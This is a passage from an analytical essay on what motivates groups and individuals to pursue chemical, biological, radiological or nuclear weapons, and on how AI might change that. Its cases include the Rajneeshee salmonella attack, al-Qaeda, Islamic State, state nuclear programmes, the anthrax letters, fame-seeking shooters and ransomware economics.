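The followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had a much smaller aim. Second Thoughts notes that they wanted to influence a local election in Oregon, where they had a commune. In 1984 they spread salmonella in restaurants there to make residents too ill to vote against the commune's candidates, and 751 people fell ill. Nobody died, but *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023) includes the attack among only a handful of mass-casualty terrorist attacks with chemical or biological agents.

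The group needed many people to fall ill at once without suspecting an attack, which a bomb could not achieve, and deaths would only have brought more investigators. This limited aim led the group to a biological weapon but also kept the attack's severity low. The attack did not win the election, but health officials at first blamed careless food handling and learned the truth only about a year later, when the commune was breaking up.

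### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's leaders have given several reasons for wanting weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, quotes Osama bin Laden calling it a religious duty to acquire them. Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a senior leader, presented their use as retaliation for weapons that the United States had used in Iraq and that Israel had used in Gaza. Saif al-Adel, who now leads the group in practice, wrote in 2023 that nothing else would deter America, Europe and Russia, and that using them would depend on what the enemy did.

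Al-Adel's argument resembles the one governments use to justify nuclear weapons. It also gives al-Qaeda a reason to exaggerate its capabilities, because a deterrent works if the enemy believes it exists. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he already had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. He almost certainly had no nuclear weapon, so such statements are better evidence of what the group wanted than of what it had.

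Al-Qaeda's actual work was more modest. In the 1990s, according to Harmouch, it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, and a test in Cyprus showed the uranium was genuine. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, thinks the group had very likely bought radioactive waste. Both could be right if they are describing different purchases, and even genuine uranium may not be usable in a bomb. Before September 2001 bin Laden also met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his job because of his militant views. Mahmood drew him a sketch of a nuclear bomb, but building one would have required far more.

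Al-Qaeda's biological programme relied on hired experts. Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain, set up a laboratory in Afghanistan and worked on anthrax until the American invasion in 2001. Harmouch reports that they obtained strains of the bacterium. Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and bioterrorism", 2026), a Russian summary of an article by the researchers Marshall and Juelich, reports that al-Qaeda had hoped recruiting a specialist would be the quickest, safest and cheapest way to a weapon, but that Ahmed was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself. He also complained that he lacked money, staff and time and that dangerous strains were hard to get.

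Harmouch and Bergen disagree about why al-Qaeda never carried out a large attack with weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch argues that the group had the will and even the technical ability, but that the United States and its allies prevented an attack by destroying laboratories, breaking up plots and killing specialists. Her best source is Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who gives most of the credit to American agencies, especially the CIA and the National Security Agency. Morell knew the secret record, but he was also praising his own organisation. Bergen thinks that such weapons were too hard to make.

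The disagreement matters because police and armies can be withdrawn. Harmouch points out that al-Qaeda has regained safe havens in Afghanistan, where the United Nations reported up to eight new training camps in 2024, and that American intelligence agencies can see much less there than they could before the troops left. If pressure from police and armies held the group back, the risk has already risen, regardless of AI. If the main obstacle was the difficulty of the work, the havens matter less and AI matters more.

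### Islamic State

Islamic State is close to a test of these explanations because it controlled territory for several years. It grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off chlorine bombs between late 2006 and mid-2007. The explosions killed people, but the CIA officer who ran operations against the bombers told Bergen that the chlorine killed nobody. American forces killed or captured many of the people responsible.

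At its height Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, whom it could tax as it liked. It recruited 40,000 militants from abroad. It used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi troops and Kurdish forces in Syria, and from 2015 to 2017 it made mustard gas. The mustard gas was much weaker than what armies used in the First World War. Bergen concludes that even with these resources the group could not create an effective programme.

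This supports the view that the weapons were hard to make, but it is not conclusive. Islamic State was fighting a war on several fronts, so its specialists never worked in peace. It also needed such weapons less than Aum did, because it wanted to take and hold territory and could do that mostly with rifles, car bombs and infantry. It used chemical weapons as a supplement, mainly against soldiers.

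Islamic State's supporters abroad have also mostly chosen ordinary weapons. Police arrested two for trying to make the poison ricin, one in Cologne in 2018 and the other, a doctor linked to the group's Afghan affiliate, in India in 2025. Neither carried out an attack. Omar Mateen killed 49 people with guns in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, and another supporter killed 14 with a truck in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Mateen had no training from any terrorist group, yet he killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters of 2001.

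### Was the fear exaggerated?

Bergen believes that the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction was greatly exaggerated after 2001 but may now be justified. American officials had discounted al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September and then overcorrected. The anthrax letters a few weeks later and the news of Mahmood's meeting with bin Laden added to the fear, and Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The same fear helped bring about the invasion of Iraq. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and over 4,400 American service members. The war was supposed to prevent an alliance between Saddam Hussein and al-Qaeda, but it brought some of his former officials together with al-Qaeda in Iraq, the group that went on to use chlorine.

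Bergen now expects that terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens, because AI and synthetic biology are lowering the barriers that stopped Aum and Islamic State. He cites 16 new viruses that Stanford scientists designed with an AI program in 2026. These infect bacteria, not people, and he acknowledges that such work still needs special laboratories. He also stresses that terrorists are often well educated. Of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets, more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. But the most common subject was engineering, which is better preparation for building bombs than for growing viruses. The selection effect that Amodei describes may also skew the sample.

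He takes today's warnings more seriously partly because they come from the leaders of AI companies and not from politicians. This reason is weaker than it seems, because although those leaders know what their systems can do, they know no more than anyone else about how terrorists choose weapons. A warning that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous is also a kind of advertisement.

Others think the old mistake is being repeated. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI*, argues that fears of technological disaster distracted the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s and that warnings about AI are now doing the same. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, accept that concerns about AI and biology may be valid, but don't want them to draw attention away from existing threats, such as Russia's use of a chemical weapon in Ukraine. The Iraq war shows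 how much harm an exaggerated fear can do. But it is poor evidence about AI, because Bergen's account of the past depends on the weapons being hard to make, and people disagree about whether they still are.

### What the statistics add

A few colourful cases can mislead, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many groups. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman report that only 433 of the 181,691 terrorist incidents in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2017 involved CBRN weapons, or about one in 420. A second database, which also includes plots and failed attempts, contains 517 cases from 1990 to 2017. The perpetrators used a weapon in 224 of them. These totals include crude poisons and chlorine as well as any more ambitious weapons.

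*Connections Can Be Toxic* (Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer, 2012) was one of the first quantitative studies with worldwide coverage. It used public information on terrorist organisations to see which characteristics went with pursuit of CBRN weapons. Organisations were more likely to pursue them if they had allies, or if they were based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong links to the rest of the world. The study found no significant relationship with religion, although earlier writers, working from case histories, had believed that religious groups were especially dangerous. *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting*, a summary by START, the research consortium to which the three belong, adds that larger organisations were more likely to seek such weapons and inexperienced ones were less likely to use them.

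Most of the factors that mattered in 2012 affect what a group can do. Allies can pass on skills, a large group can spare people for a long project, and equipment is easier to buy in a country with a lot of foreign trade. So these results are consistent with many groups being interested in such weapons, but only a few thinking it worth trying to get them.

Asal, Avdan and Ackerman then looked at behaviour, following 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012. Those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. They interpret such attacks as a willingness to break taboos in order to shock, and see CBRN weapons as part of the same strategy of spreading fear. That is plausible, but a group that hates everything outside its own creed might also destroy shrines and seek poison gas out of that hatred, without much thought of the audience.

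McCann (2021), by contrast, found that religious groups were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons between 1990 and 2016, even when he excluded chemical weapons. He built a new collection of cases, the CBRN Terrorism Dataset, and used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. A country's wealth and type of government made almost no difference, whereas the 2012 study had found more pursuit in authoritarian countries. Further regressions on the same data suggest that the strongest predictors are acting alone, having an Islamic ideology and living in a country with little ethnic division.

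### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they cover different people. *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015) includes only organisations that fought a government in a conflict that caused at least 25 battle deaths in at least one year from 1998 to 2012. This rule would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, the Rajneeshees and all lone attackers. Researchers cannot use data on organisations alone to find out whether individuals are more likely than organisations to pursue these weapons.

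The years a study covers also matter. A study of 1998 to 2012 leaves out Aum's whole programme and Islamic State's mustard gas. Both groups were religious, and both fall within McCann's period.

Researchers also disagree about which attackers count as religious. Some put people who attack abortion clinics under "single-issue" terrorism, together with animal-rights extremists. McCann moved them to the religious category and sorted the other single-issue attackers by ideology, and he reports that many earlier findings then lost support.

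An invented example shows how much classification can matter. Suppose there are 100 religious and 100 secular groups, and 10 of each seek CBRN weapons, so that religion makes no difference. Now suppose we reclassify 10 of the secular groups as religious because they oppose abortion on religious grounds, and 6 of those 10 sought the weapons. The share that sought them rises to 16 of 110 religious groups (about 15%) and falls to 4 of 90 secular groups (about 4%). Religion now seems to more than triple the risk, only because we changed how we classified the groups.

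Statistical controls can also hide an effect. If jihadist groups are more likely than others to form alliances, a regression that includes alliances may understate the effect of religion by counting some of it as an effect of alliances. On the other hand, if police watch jihadists more closely than other extremists, they will discover more jihadist plots, and religion will look more important than it is.

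Neither side has really measured motive, because "religious" covers both Aum, which wanted to end the world, and groups that want to govern a province or close a clinic. A group's goals should be a better guide to the weapons it wants than whether it is religious. Other researchers have tested this idea on conventional weapons, for which there is far more data.

### Aims and the choice of ordinary weapons

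*Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2007) examined a random sample of terrorist incidents and found large differences between groups in their choice of weapons and technology. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) tried to explain such differences with data on more than 350 organisations. Nearly all modern terrorists use guns or bombs. A gun is more precise, but it exposes the attacker, so a group with few recruits should prefer bombs. A group that wants to keep order in a territory needs guns, because bombs are unsuitable for policing. The data broadly supported this account, in which both aims and size matter, but it didn't work well for militias or for groups whose goals cross national borders. The second exception matters for assessing the risk of catastrophe, because al-Qaeda is such a group.

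*Do the Means Match the Ends* (Talibova and Wayne, 2017) classified 600 organisations, responsible for 69,540 attacks between 1970 and 2015, by whether their goals were limited or maximalist. Limited goals include changing a policy or gaining more autonomy for a region. Maximalist goals include secession, overthrowing a government, social revolution and creating a new empire.

The reasoning is that a government might grant a limited demand to end a campaign of violence, so a group with limited goals has reason to hurt the public steadily with inexpensive attacks. No government will agree to its own destruction, so a maximalist group, which seeks that destruction, needs to grow strong enough to take power by force. A spectacular attack can help by attracting recruits and sponsors or by provoking a brutal response that turns people against the state. Maximalist groups would therefore be expected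 to prefer "sensational" weapons and government targets.

The results went in the expected direction, but the differences were small. Maximalist groups used sensational weapons in 56% of their attacks, compared with 49% for limited groups. They chose government targets 73% of the time, compared with 62%. After adjusting for size, ideology and other factors, Talibova and Wayne found that an attack by a maximalist group killed or wounded about 1.2 more people than one by a limited group. The average for all attacks was 6.4. Goals made no significant difference to how often groups attacked. The full casualty model, including goals, explained less than 1% of the variation between attacks.

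"Sensational" is also a broad term, covering every bomb and firebomb as well as CBRN weapons, so the study is mostly about the choice between explosives and guns. Secession counts as a maximalist goal, so a movement that wants independence for one province is in the same class as Islamic State. Talibova and Wayne left out groups that attacked only once, which makes sense for studying campaigns but excludes any group that planned a single enormous attack.

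So aims affect ordinary terrorism, though less than one might expect from the theory. Higher stakes alone are not a good reason to assume that the effect is stronger for CBRN weapons.

### How much the record can rule out

No terrorist caused a catastrophe with CBRN weapons in the 28 years from 1990 to 2017. If such catastrophes happened at random and on average once a decade, there would be only a 6% chance of 28 years without one, so we can be fairly confident that they were rarer than that. But if they happened on average once every thirty years, the chance would be 39%. We therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the risk in that period was one catastrophe in thirty years or one in three hundred.

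We don't know how many attempts there were, either. Nobody outside Aum noticed its spraying in 1990, and if the cult had broken up before the subway attack, we might never have heard about the spraying. Intelligence agencies also keep secret some of the plots they stop. Because the databases miss such failures, they undercount attempts and overstate the share that succeeded. A lower success rate would be reassuring about the past, but the larger number of attempts would make AI more worrying, since a tool that raises the success rate does more harm when many people are already trying.

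The data may also get worse just as they become more useful. Arnold and Mauroni report that in 2024 the US government stopped funding the University of Maryland's database of CBRN incidents. The university's researchers still collect information but can no longer maintain the database.

The largest problem is that every case reflects how hard the weapons were to develop at the time. Large, experienced groups with allies were the most likely to pursue CBRN weapons when a programme took money, specialists and years of work. If AI lets a small group do without some of these, the old statistics may identify the wrong groups. The finding about individuals might then be a more useful guide, because a lone attacker has the most to gain from getting expertise without recruiting an expert.

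### Why most groups abstain, and what AI changes

Most groups have practical and strategic reasons not to try CBRN weapons, and AI affects these reasons differently.

| Reason to abstain | Evidence | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The work needs rare skills | Aum's biological failures; Islamic State's weak mustard gas | Weakens it, though laboratory work and materials remain hard |
| Leaders misjudge technical work | Aum's rushed projects | May weaken it, if leaders take the advice |
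| Preparations may attract police | Aum's shutdown in 1990 | Unclear, since AI can help both sides |
| An easier weapon is available | Shootings and vehicle attacks | Leaves it in place, or strengthens it |
| A disease is hard to aim or time | The nature of contagion | Leaves it largely in place |
| Supporters may suffer or object | Groups that depend on a community | Leaves it in place |

Marshall and Juelich, in the article that Ovchinsky summarises, reject the common argument that if Aum could not make a biological weapon, no terrorist group can. Aum had less expertise than people assume. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained in veterinary medicine and never finished his doctorate, which was in virology, whereas the cult worked mainly with bacteria. He gave important jobs to people with no biological training.

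The cult was also badly run. Secrecy kept members from knowledge they needed, people without technical understanding made the decisions, and rivalry led teams to use things nobody had tested properly. Asahara told his followers to build one piece of equipment themselves rather than wait two months for a commercial one, and their version kept breaking down. Marshall and Juelich think AI could supply missing expertise and help a group learn from failure, and they note that extremists such as Boko Haram already use it in their operations.

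Aum's failure does not prove much about a better-run group, but a chatbot would not necessarily have made Aum succeed. Asahara overruled or rushed people who knew more than he did. A leader who won't wait two months for a machine may also ignore a chatbot's advice to wait. AI would probably help most where a group has patient leaders and lacks only knowledge, which sounds more like al-Qaeda's programme than Aum's.

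The strategic reasons for avoiding bioweapons are harder to remove. The biosecurity practitioners interviewed for Second Thoughts say that bioweapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and can't easily protect friends from it, because a vaccination programme is hard to hide. For almost any practical purpose, a gun, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI also makes several of these alternatives easier, so attackers have no clear reason to switch to bioweapons unless AI helps much more with biology.

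Other researchers describe terrorists as cautious users of technology. Bergen quotes Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, who find that terrorists usually favour accessible and reliable tools. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to help extremists mainly with propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning, and does not think it will transform terrorism overnight. AI should also give the authorities better tools against terrorists. These descriptions fit the typical terrorist quite well, but a single atypical group could cause a catastrophe.

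Second Thoughts mentions some developments that could make attacks with weapons of mass destruction more likely. Automated laboratories could reduce the need for manual skill. Large economic upheavals could leave more people with a grudge. A pathogen that affected only people of a certain ancestry, if anyone could ever make one, would be much easier to aim, and so would appeal to groups that now have good reason to avoid using disease as a weapon.

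The strength of the strategic reasons depends on whom an attacker wants to protect. They hardly applied to Aum, but applied strongly to Islamic State while it had towns to govern. Al-Qaeda is somewhere in between. It claims to fight for Muslims, who live in almost every country and would die in large numbers in any pandemic. That should make it prefer chemical or radiological weapons, or a disease that does not spread from person to person, such as anthrax. But Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda wrote with interest in its publications about how COVID-19 had ruined economies and pinned down armies. A group that values disruption more than deaths might persuade itself that a contagious disease was worth the risk to its own side.

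## Prestige: states, scientists and fame-seeking attackers

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction mainly for the harm they could do to an enemy. Other actors care more about how a weapon or an attack will improve their reputation. A government may want other governments to treat it as an important power. A scientist may want professional standing, which brings funding and respect. A killer or a hacker may want fame, with the general public or in a small circle online.

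All of these are forms of prestige, but they lead to different acts because they require different things to be public.

| What the actor wants | Whose opinion counts | What they have to see | Do they have to know who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standing | Other governments and the country's own voters | The weapon, but not its use | Yes |
| Professional standing | Colleagues, managers and funders | The danger the scientist works on | No, and discovery would ruin the scientist |
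| Personal fame | The public, or a group online | The attack | Yes, by name or alias |

### National standing

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) compares three explanations. In the security model, a government builds nuclear weapons because it faces a serious military threat that it can't meet in another way. Each new nuclear power then frightens its neighbours into doing the same. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians who would gain from a weapons programme push for one and use foreign threats to justify it. In the norms model, a government builds the weapons, or refuses to, because it thinks the choice shows what kind of country it leads. Sagan compares the weapons with flags, Olympic teams and national airlines. Some poor countries run an airline because they think a modern state has to have one.

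France is Sagan's main case for the norms model. The French government started secret nuclear weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955. Both came before the Suez crisis of 1956, when France had to abandon its invasion of Egypt and, in the usual account, learned that it could not rely on American protection from the Soviet Union. Britain had to withdraw from Egypt too, even though it had the bomb by then. Sagan also lists seven other European countries, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, that faced a similar threat and could have built nuclear weapons but didn't.

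He thinks France was different because it had lost its old rank. It came out of the Second World War on the winning side but much weaker, and its empire was breaking up. A 1951 national plan aimed to ensure that France would still be important in ten years. Charles de Gaulle, who later became president, told a strategist that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

The comparison with other countries is weaker than it looks, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and Sweden worked towards a bomb for years before giving up. De Gaulle was out of office when the French programme began, so his views better explain why France continued the programme than why it started.

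In India, national prestige seems to have mattered because it appealed to voters. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India, but India did not explode a nuclear device until May 1974. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how they would use such a weapon, and the defence minister heard about the test only ten days beforehand. Gandhi's government was very unpopular at the time. In a poll the following month, nine in ten of the people who had heard of the test said they were proud of it, and support for Gandhi rose by a third. The polling institute attributed some of that rise to her crackdown on a railway strike.

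Sagan treats India as a case of domestic politics, and admits nobody knows what Indira Gandhi was thinking. But a nuclear test could win her votes only because the public saw it as a national achievement, so the domestic and norms explanations are hard to separate here.

Ukraine also wanted international standing, but it gave up its nuclear weapons. It had more than 4,000 of them on its soil when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Public support for keeping them rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993. Yet parliament voted in November 1994 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and the last weapons left in 1996. Sagan argues that the treaty, which dates from 1968, had changed what the bomb stood for. A country that tested one in 1960 was joining the great powers, but by the early 1990s the latest countries seeking one were North Korea,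 Iran and Iraq. Many Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the weapons would do more for the country's reputation than keeping them.

Money mattered too, because the United States and its allies threatened economic penalties and offered to help pay for dismantling the weapons. Sagan replies that the treaty made those threats more credible and let Ukrainians see the payments as help with keeping a promise. Moscow also still controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine was giving up less than the number of weapons suggests. Other governments will have noticed how much worse the decision looks since Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022.

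Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several countries and concludes that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security concerns influence both. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost every government can point to some threat. Sagan complains that scholars often start from a decision to build weapons and then work backwards to find a threat that must have caused it. He concludes that each model explains some cases well and others badly.

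The norms model fits secret biological programmes particularly badly. The Soviet Union expanded an enormous programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and hid it for about twenty years. Iraq hid its own programme until 1995. A weapon that nobody knows about can't impress anyone, and news of a forbidden one lowers a country's standing. Fear that a rival has the same weapon explains these programmes better, as do the jobs and budgets that a secret institute provides. Norms do help explain why these governments were so secretive, but this means that shame can lead a government to hide a programme without ending it, especially when a treaty has no inspectors, as with the Biological Weapons Convention.

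A government that wants status therefore has reason to choose a capability it can display without using. The danger comes later, if the weapons start an arms race or somebody uses them in a war that began for other reasons. Sagan suggests offering other sources of prestige, such as permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council for Japan, Germany and India if they stayed non-nuclear. He also points out that measures based on one model can undermine those based on another. An American threat to use nuclear weapons first reassures allies who might otherwise build their own, but it also suggests that great powers make nuclear threats.

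### Professional standing and the anthrax letters

Sagan's domestic politics model includes scientists who favour a new weapon because the work is exciting and brings their laboratories money and prestige. They usually get their way by lobbying, but the US government believes that one scientist, who was working on a vaccine, resorted to murder.

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax at an army laboratory for more than twenty years. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

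The Department of Justice argued in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Ivins had a motive because his life's work was in danger. The existing anthrax vaccine kept failing potency tests, and his laboratory was down to its last approved batch. Critics blamed the vaccine for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. His managers were considering moving him to a different disease, and one of them recalled him protesting, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." A few months after the letters, regulators approved the vaccine even though it had not met the original potency standard. Ivins also received an award for his work.

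If this account is right, Ivins wanted to stay anonymous. The letters ended with the words "Allah is great", which cast suspicion on someone else, and discovery would have destroyed what he was trying to save. He also didn't need many deaths. The first letters told the recipients to take penicillin, which makes sense if the sender wanted alarm more than casualties. An attacker with this motive would tend to use whatever he already works on, so AI would add little to his abilities.

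But the evidence for the motive is weak. Investigators inferred it from Ivins's emails and from what happened to the vaccine afterwards, and other anthrax researchers benefited from the same events. PBS's *Government Details How Anthrax Investigation Led to Army Scientist* reports that in 2008 the federal prosecutor offered the motive as only one theory. The Department of Justice also described Ivins's paranoid thoughts and obsession with former colleagues, which may have mattered more than the vaccine.

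The sender's identity is also in doubt. The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to examine the science behind its investigation. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from a flask that Ivins maintained, but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another sample. The council called the link "not as conclusive as stated" by the Department of Justice. It also found no scientific basis for judging how much skill the sender needed. It took no position on whether Ivins was guilty and did not examine the behavioural evidence.

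PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* reported that the FBI answered later criticism by saying the science was never its only reason for naming Ivins. That is fair, but the rest of the case is largely circumstantial, and the bureau had earlier investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared.

One disputed case is thin evidence for a policy. Laboratories can lower the risk from insiders whatever their motives, for example by not letting anyone work alone with dangerous material. Steadier funding might also help a little if it meant researchers no longer needed a scare to keep a programme alive. But a government can hardly refuse to improve its defences after an attack just to avoid rewarding the attacker. Sagan suggests supporting civilian research so that scientists in weapons programmes can find work and respect elsewhere. He derives this from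 the domestic politics model and does not test whether it works.

### Killers who want to be famous

In *Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters* (2016), the criminologist Adam Lankford studied people who carried out public shootings, usually with at least some strangers among the victims. He counted attackers as fame-seeking only if they had said or written something that revealed a wish for fame. A suicide note, a political cause or a theatrical attack was not enough. He searched every note, video and report he could find, and identified 24 fame-seekers between 1966 and 2015, 18 of them in the United States.

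Lankford then compared those 18 with 201 other American attackers. The fame-seekers killed an average of 7.2 people, compared with 3.0 for the others, and wounded 8.0, compared with 3.9. Their average age was 20, compared with 35 for the others.

The difference in deaths may partly reflect how he found the cases. After a very deadly attack, police and journalists search the attacker's writings thoroughly, so they are more likely to find a remark about fame. Two attacks also raise the average considerably. The killers at Virginia Tech and Sandy Hook Elementary School account for nearly half of the roughly 130 deaths that the 18 attackers caused. Without those two, the average falls to about 4.5, which is still higher than 3.0 but no longer more than double. Some of the statements are also ambiguous. One teenager said he wanted his story told so that schools and social services would listen.

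Lankford predicted that fame-seekers would try to beat earlier death tolls and find new kinds of target. Some already thought this way. The Sandy Hook killer had discussed online which school attackers were the most famous and why. He was impressed when a man in Norway set a new record in 2011 by killing 77 people, eight of them with a bomb.

Later research supports the prediction about novelty. Succar, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Fame through surprise*, scored 189 American mass shootings by how surprising they were. Fame-seekers' attacks were more surprising on average. More surprising attacks also became more famous, even after the researchers allowed for the number of victims. Lankford and Silver (2020), in *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?*, found that American public mass shootings have become much deadlier, and they think more attackers now want to kill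 large numbers of people.

Someone who wants fame therefore needs an attack that is visible, clearly their own, and either bigger or stranger than earlier ones. A disease suits this purpose poorly because it spreads slowly, most of its victims die far from the attacker, and officials may not realise that anyone caused it, as happened with the Rajneeshees. The attacker could claim responsibility, but many other people could falsely claim it too. A sudden blackout or a release of poison gas would suit a fame-seeker much better.

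The wish to set records is the main reason to worry that fame-seekers would cause a catastrophe. One person can shoot only so many people, so anyone determined to kill far more than 77 has reason to consider other weapons. AI might put some of these within their reach, and the first mass killing that depended on AI would be news for that reason alone. The shame attached to a weapon, which helped persuade Ukraine to give up its nuclear arms, could make it more attractive to these attackers, because breaking a taboo gets attention. Lankford's data cannot show whether fame-seekers will switch to other weapons, since he studied only people who used guns.

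### Whether to withhold publicity

Many attackers expect to die, so punishment means little to them, but withholding publicity would reduce what they gain. In *Don't Name Them, Don't Show Them, But Report Everything Else*, Lankford and Madfis propose that news organisations leave out attackers' names and pictures but publish the rest of the story.

Live Science's *Experts Call for Mass Killers' Names to Be Kept Quiet* reports that the scholars and police professionals who signed an open letter in favour of withholding killers' names gave different reasons. Some thought it would deter people who want fame, some that it would reduce imitation, and others that it would stop attackers from competing to kill the most people. If only the last group is right, withholding names would make attacks less severe without reducing the number of attempts.

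James Alan Fox, who studies mass shootings at Northeastern University, disagrees with the proposal. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Should mass shooters remain nameless?*, he blames excessive coverage full of irrelevant details about the killers, not the use of their names. Reason's *Are the Media Making Mass Shootings Worse?* suggests that secrecy might hide patterns that could help prevent later attacks. Lankford answers that the press can still report warning signs and backgrounds.

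Attackers imitate one another. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* describes several later attackers who referred to the man who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. One of them, who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022, had written the Pittsburgh killer's name on a gun. But these people shared his hatreds and might have attacked somebody anyway. To establish contagion, researchers have to show that coverage increases the number of attacks. The effect of coverage is hard to separate from the effect of the attack itself, because the deadliest attacks get the most coverage.

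Attackers can also publish for themselves. The man who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 broadcast the killings live on Facebook, as *Forensic psychiatry in the age of the internet* recounts. Lankford accepts that names will get out, but thinks attackers will have less incentive if the large news organisations refuse to print them. He is probably right about attackers who want worldwide fame. The proposal seems worth trying even on weak evidence, because readers lose very little when a newspaper leaves out a name.

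### Rank in online groups

Newspaper coverage matters much less to someone who mainly wants to impress a small group online. The Sandy Hook killer spent over two years on a forum whose members idolised mass murderers. In some networks, members must harm others to gain rank. The best known is 764, which began in about 2021. Its members coerce children into hurting themselves or making sexual images, then share the recordings to raise their standing. The FBI has warned that some of them do it for a sense of fame.

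Because members need proof more than publicity, they favour acts they can record, often against a single victim. These acts are terrible but fall far below the catastrophic threshold. They could still lead to something larger, because members have to do worse things as the group gets used to the old ones. Small steps may also draw in people who would never have begun with a large attack. Most of the evidence comes from police warnings and criminal cases. It shows that members compete for rank, but not how many would stop if there were no rank to win.

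Their need for proof is also a weakness, since every recording is evidence for the police. Undercover officers can make members afraid to share recordings, and platforms can close the groups down. A closed group will probably start again elsewhere under a new name, but members who move may lose some of the rank they had earned, which would make starting again less attractive.

### Status among hackers

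Young hackers also compete for the respect of their peers, usually with much less cruelty. In 2022 a loose group called Lapsus$, which included teenagers, broke into companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. It boasted about its attacks on a public channel and let followers vote on whose data to leak next. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the group, concluded in 2023 that the hackers had acted at different times for notoriety, money and amusement. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in 2017 that young offenders often cared more about the challenge and proving themselves to peers than about money. That finding came largely from interviews with offenders, who may have played down money as a motive.

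Hackers who want status have reason to attack famous organisations and announce it quickly. They want credit under an alias but don't want the police to learn their real names, so the threat of arrest should deter them more than it deters a gunman who expects to die. They could cause a catastrophe through recklessness, such as by damaging equipment they don't understand after breaking into a power company to show that they can. AI would let more people attempt this, but it might also reduce the appeal, because hackers would get less respect for an attack that anyone could carry out with a chatbot.

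Hackers can also find a challenge, money and public recognition legally, without harming anyone. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws in their software, and the firms that manage these schemes publish rankings of the best contributors. More than 1,400 people took part in the US Defense Department's first bounty programme in 2016, and they found 138 flaws that qualified for payment.

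Bug bounties clearly help companies to fix software, but there is little evidence that they prevent crime. The people who sign up are probably more law-abiding than those who don't, and a high place in a company's ranking may not impress members of a criminal forum. Researchers could test the effect on crime by offering training and bounty work to a random half of the young people whom police have warned about hacking, then checking whether fewer of them reoffend than in the other half.

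## Profit: what the records of cybercrime show

Most cybercriminals care more about money than reputation. They leave better records than terrorists do, because they attack often and because ransomware gangs usually collect ransoms in Bitcoin, whose transactions are public. The recorded attacks fall far short of a catastrophe, but there are thousands of them, enough to show how people who want money choose their targets.

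### How ransomware makes money

A gang can charge only what a victim is willing to pay. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) treats this as a single number for each victim, which depends on how much the files matter and whether the victim trusts the criminals to return them. Someone whose files are worth $1,000 may refuse to pay anything if she expects nothing back. The gang's profit is then

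**Profit = sum over paying victims of (ransom − cost of handling the payment) − fixed costs**

A gang has reason to find out what each victim can afford, because it earns the most by demanding that amount and gets nothing if it demands more.

Several people usually share the proceeds of a ransomware attack. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) explains that an operator develops the ransomware, while affiliates break into networks, install it and negotiate. Affiliates normally keep most of the ransom and can move to another gang for a better commission. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the gang Conti, mentions a 22.5% split on several ransoms, which was presumably the operator's share. Many affiliates buy access from specialist brokers instead of breaking in themselves.

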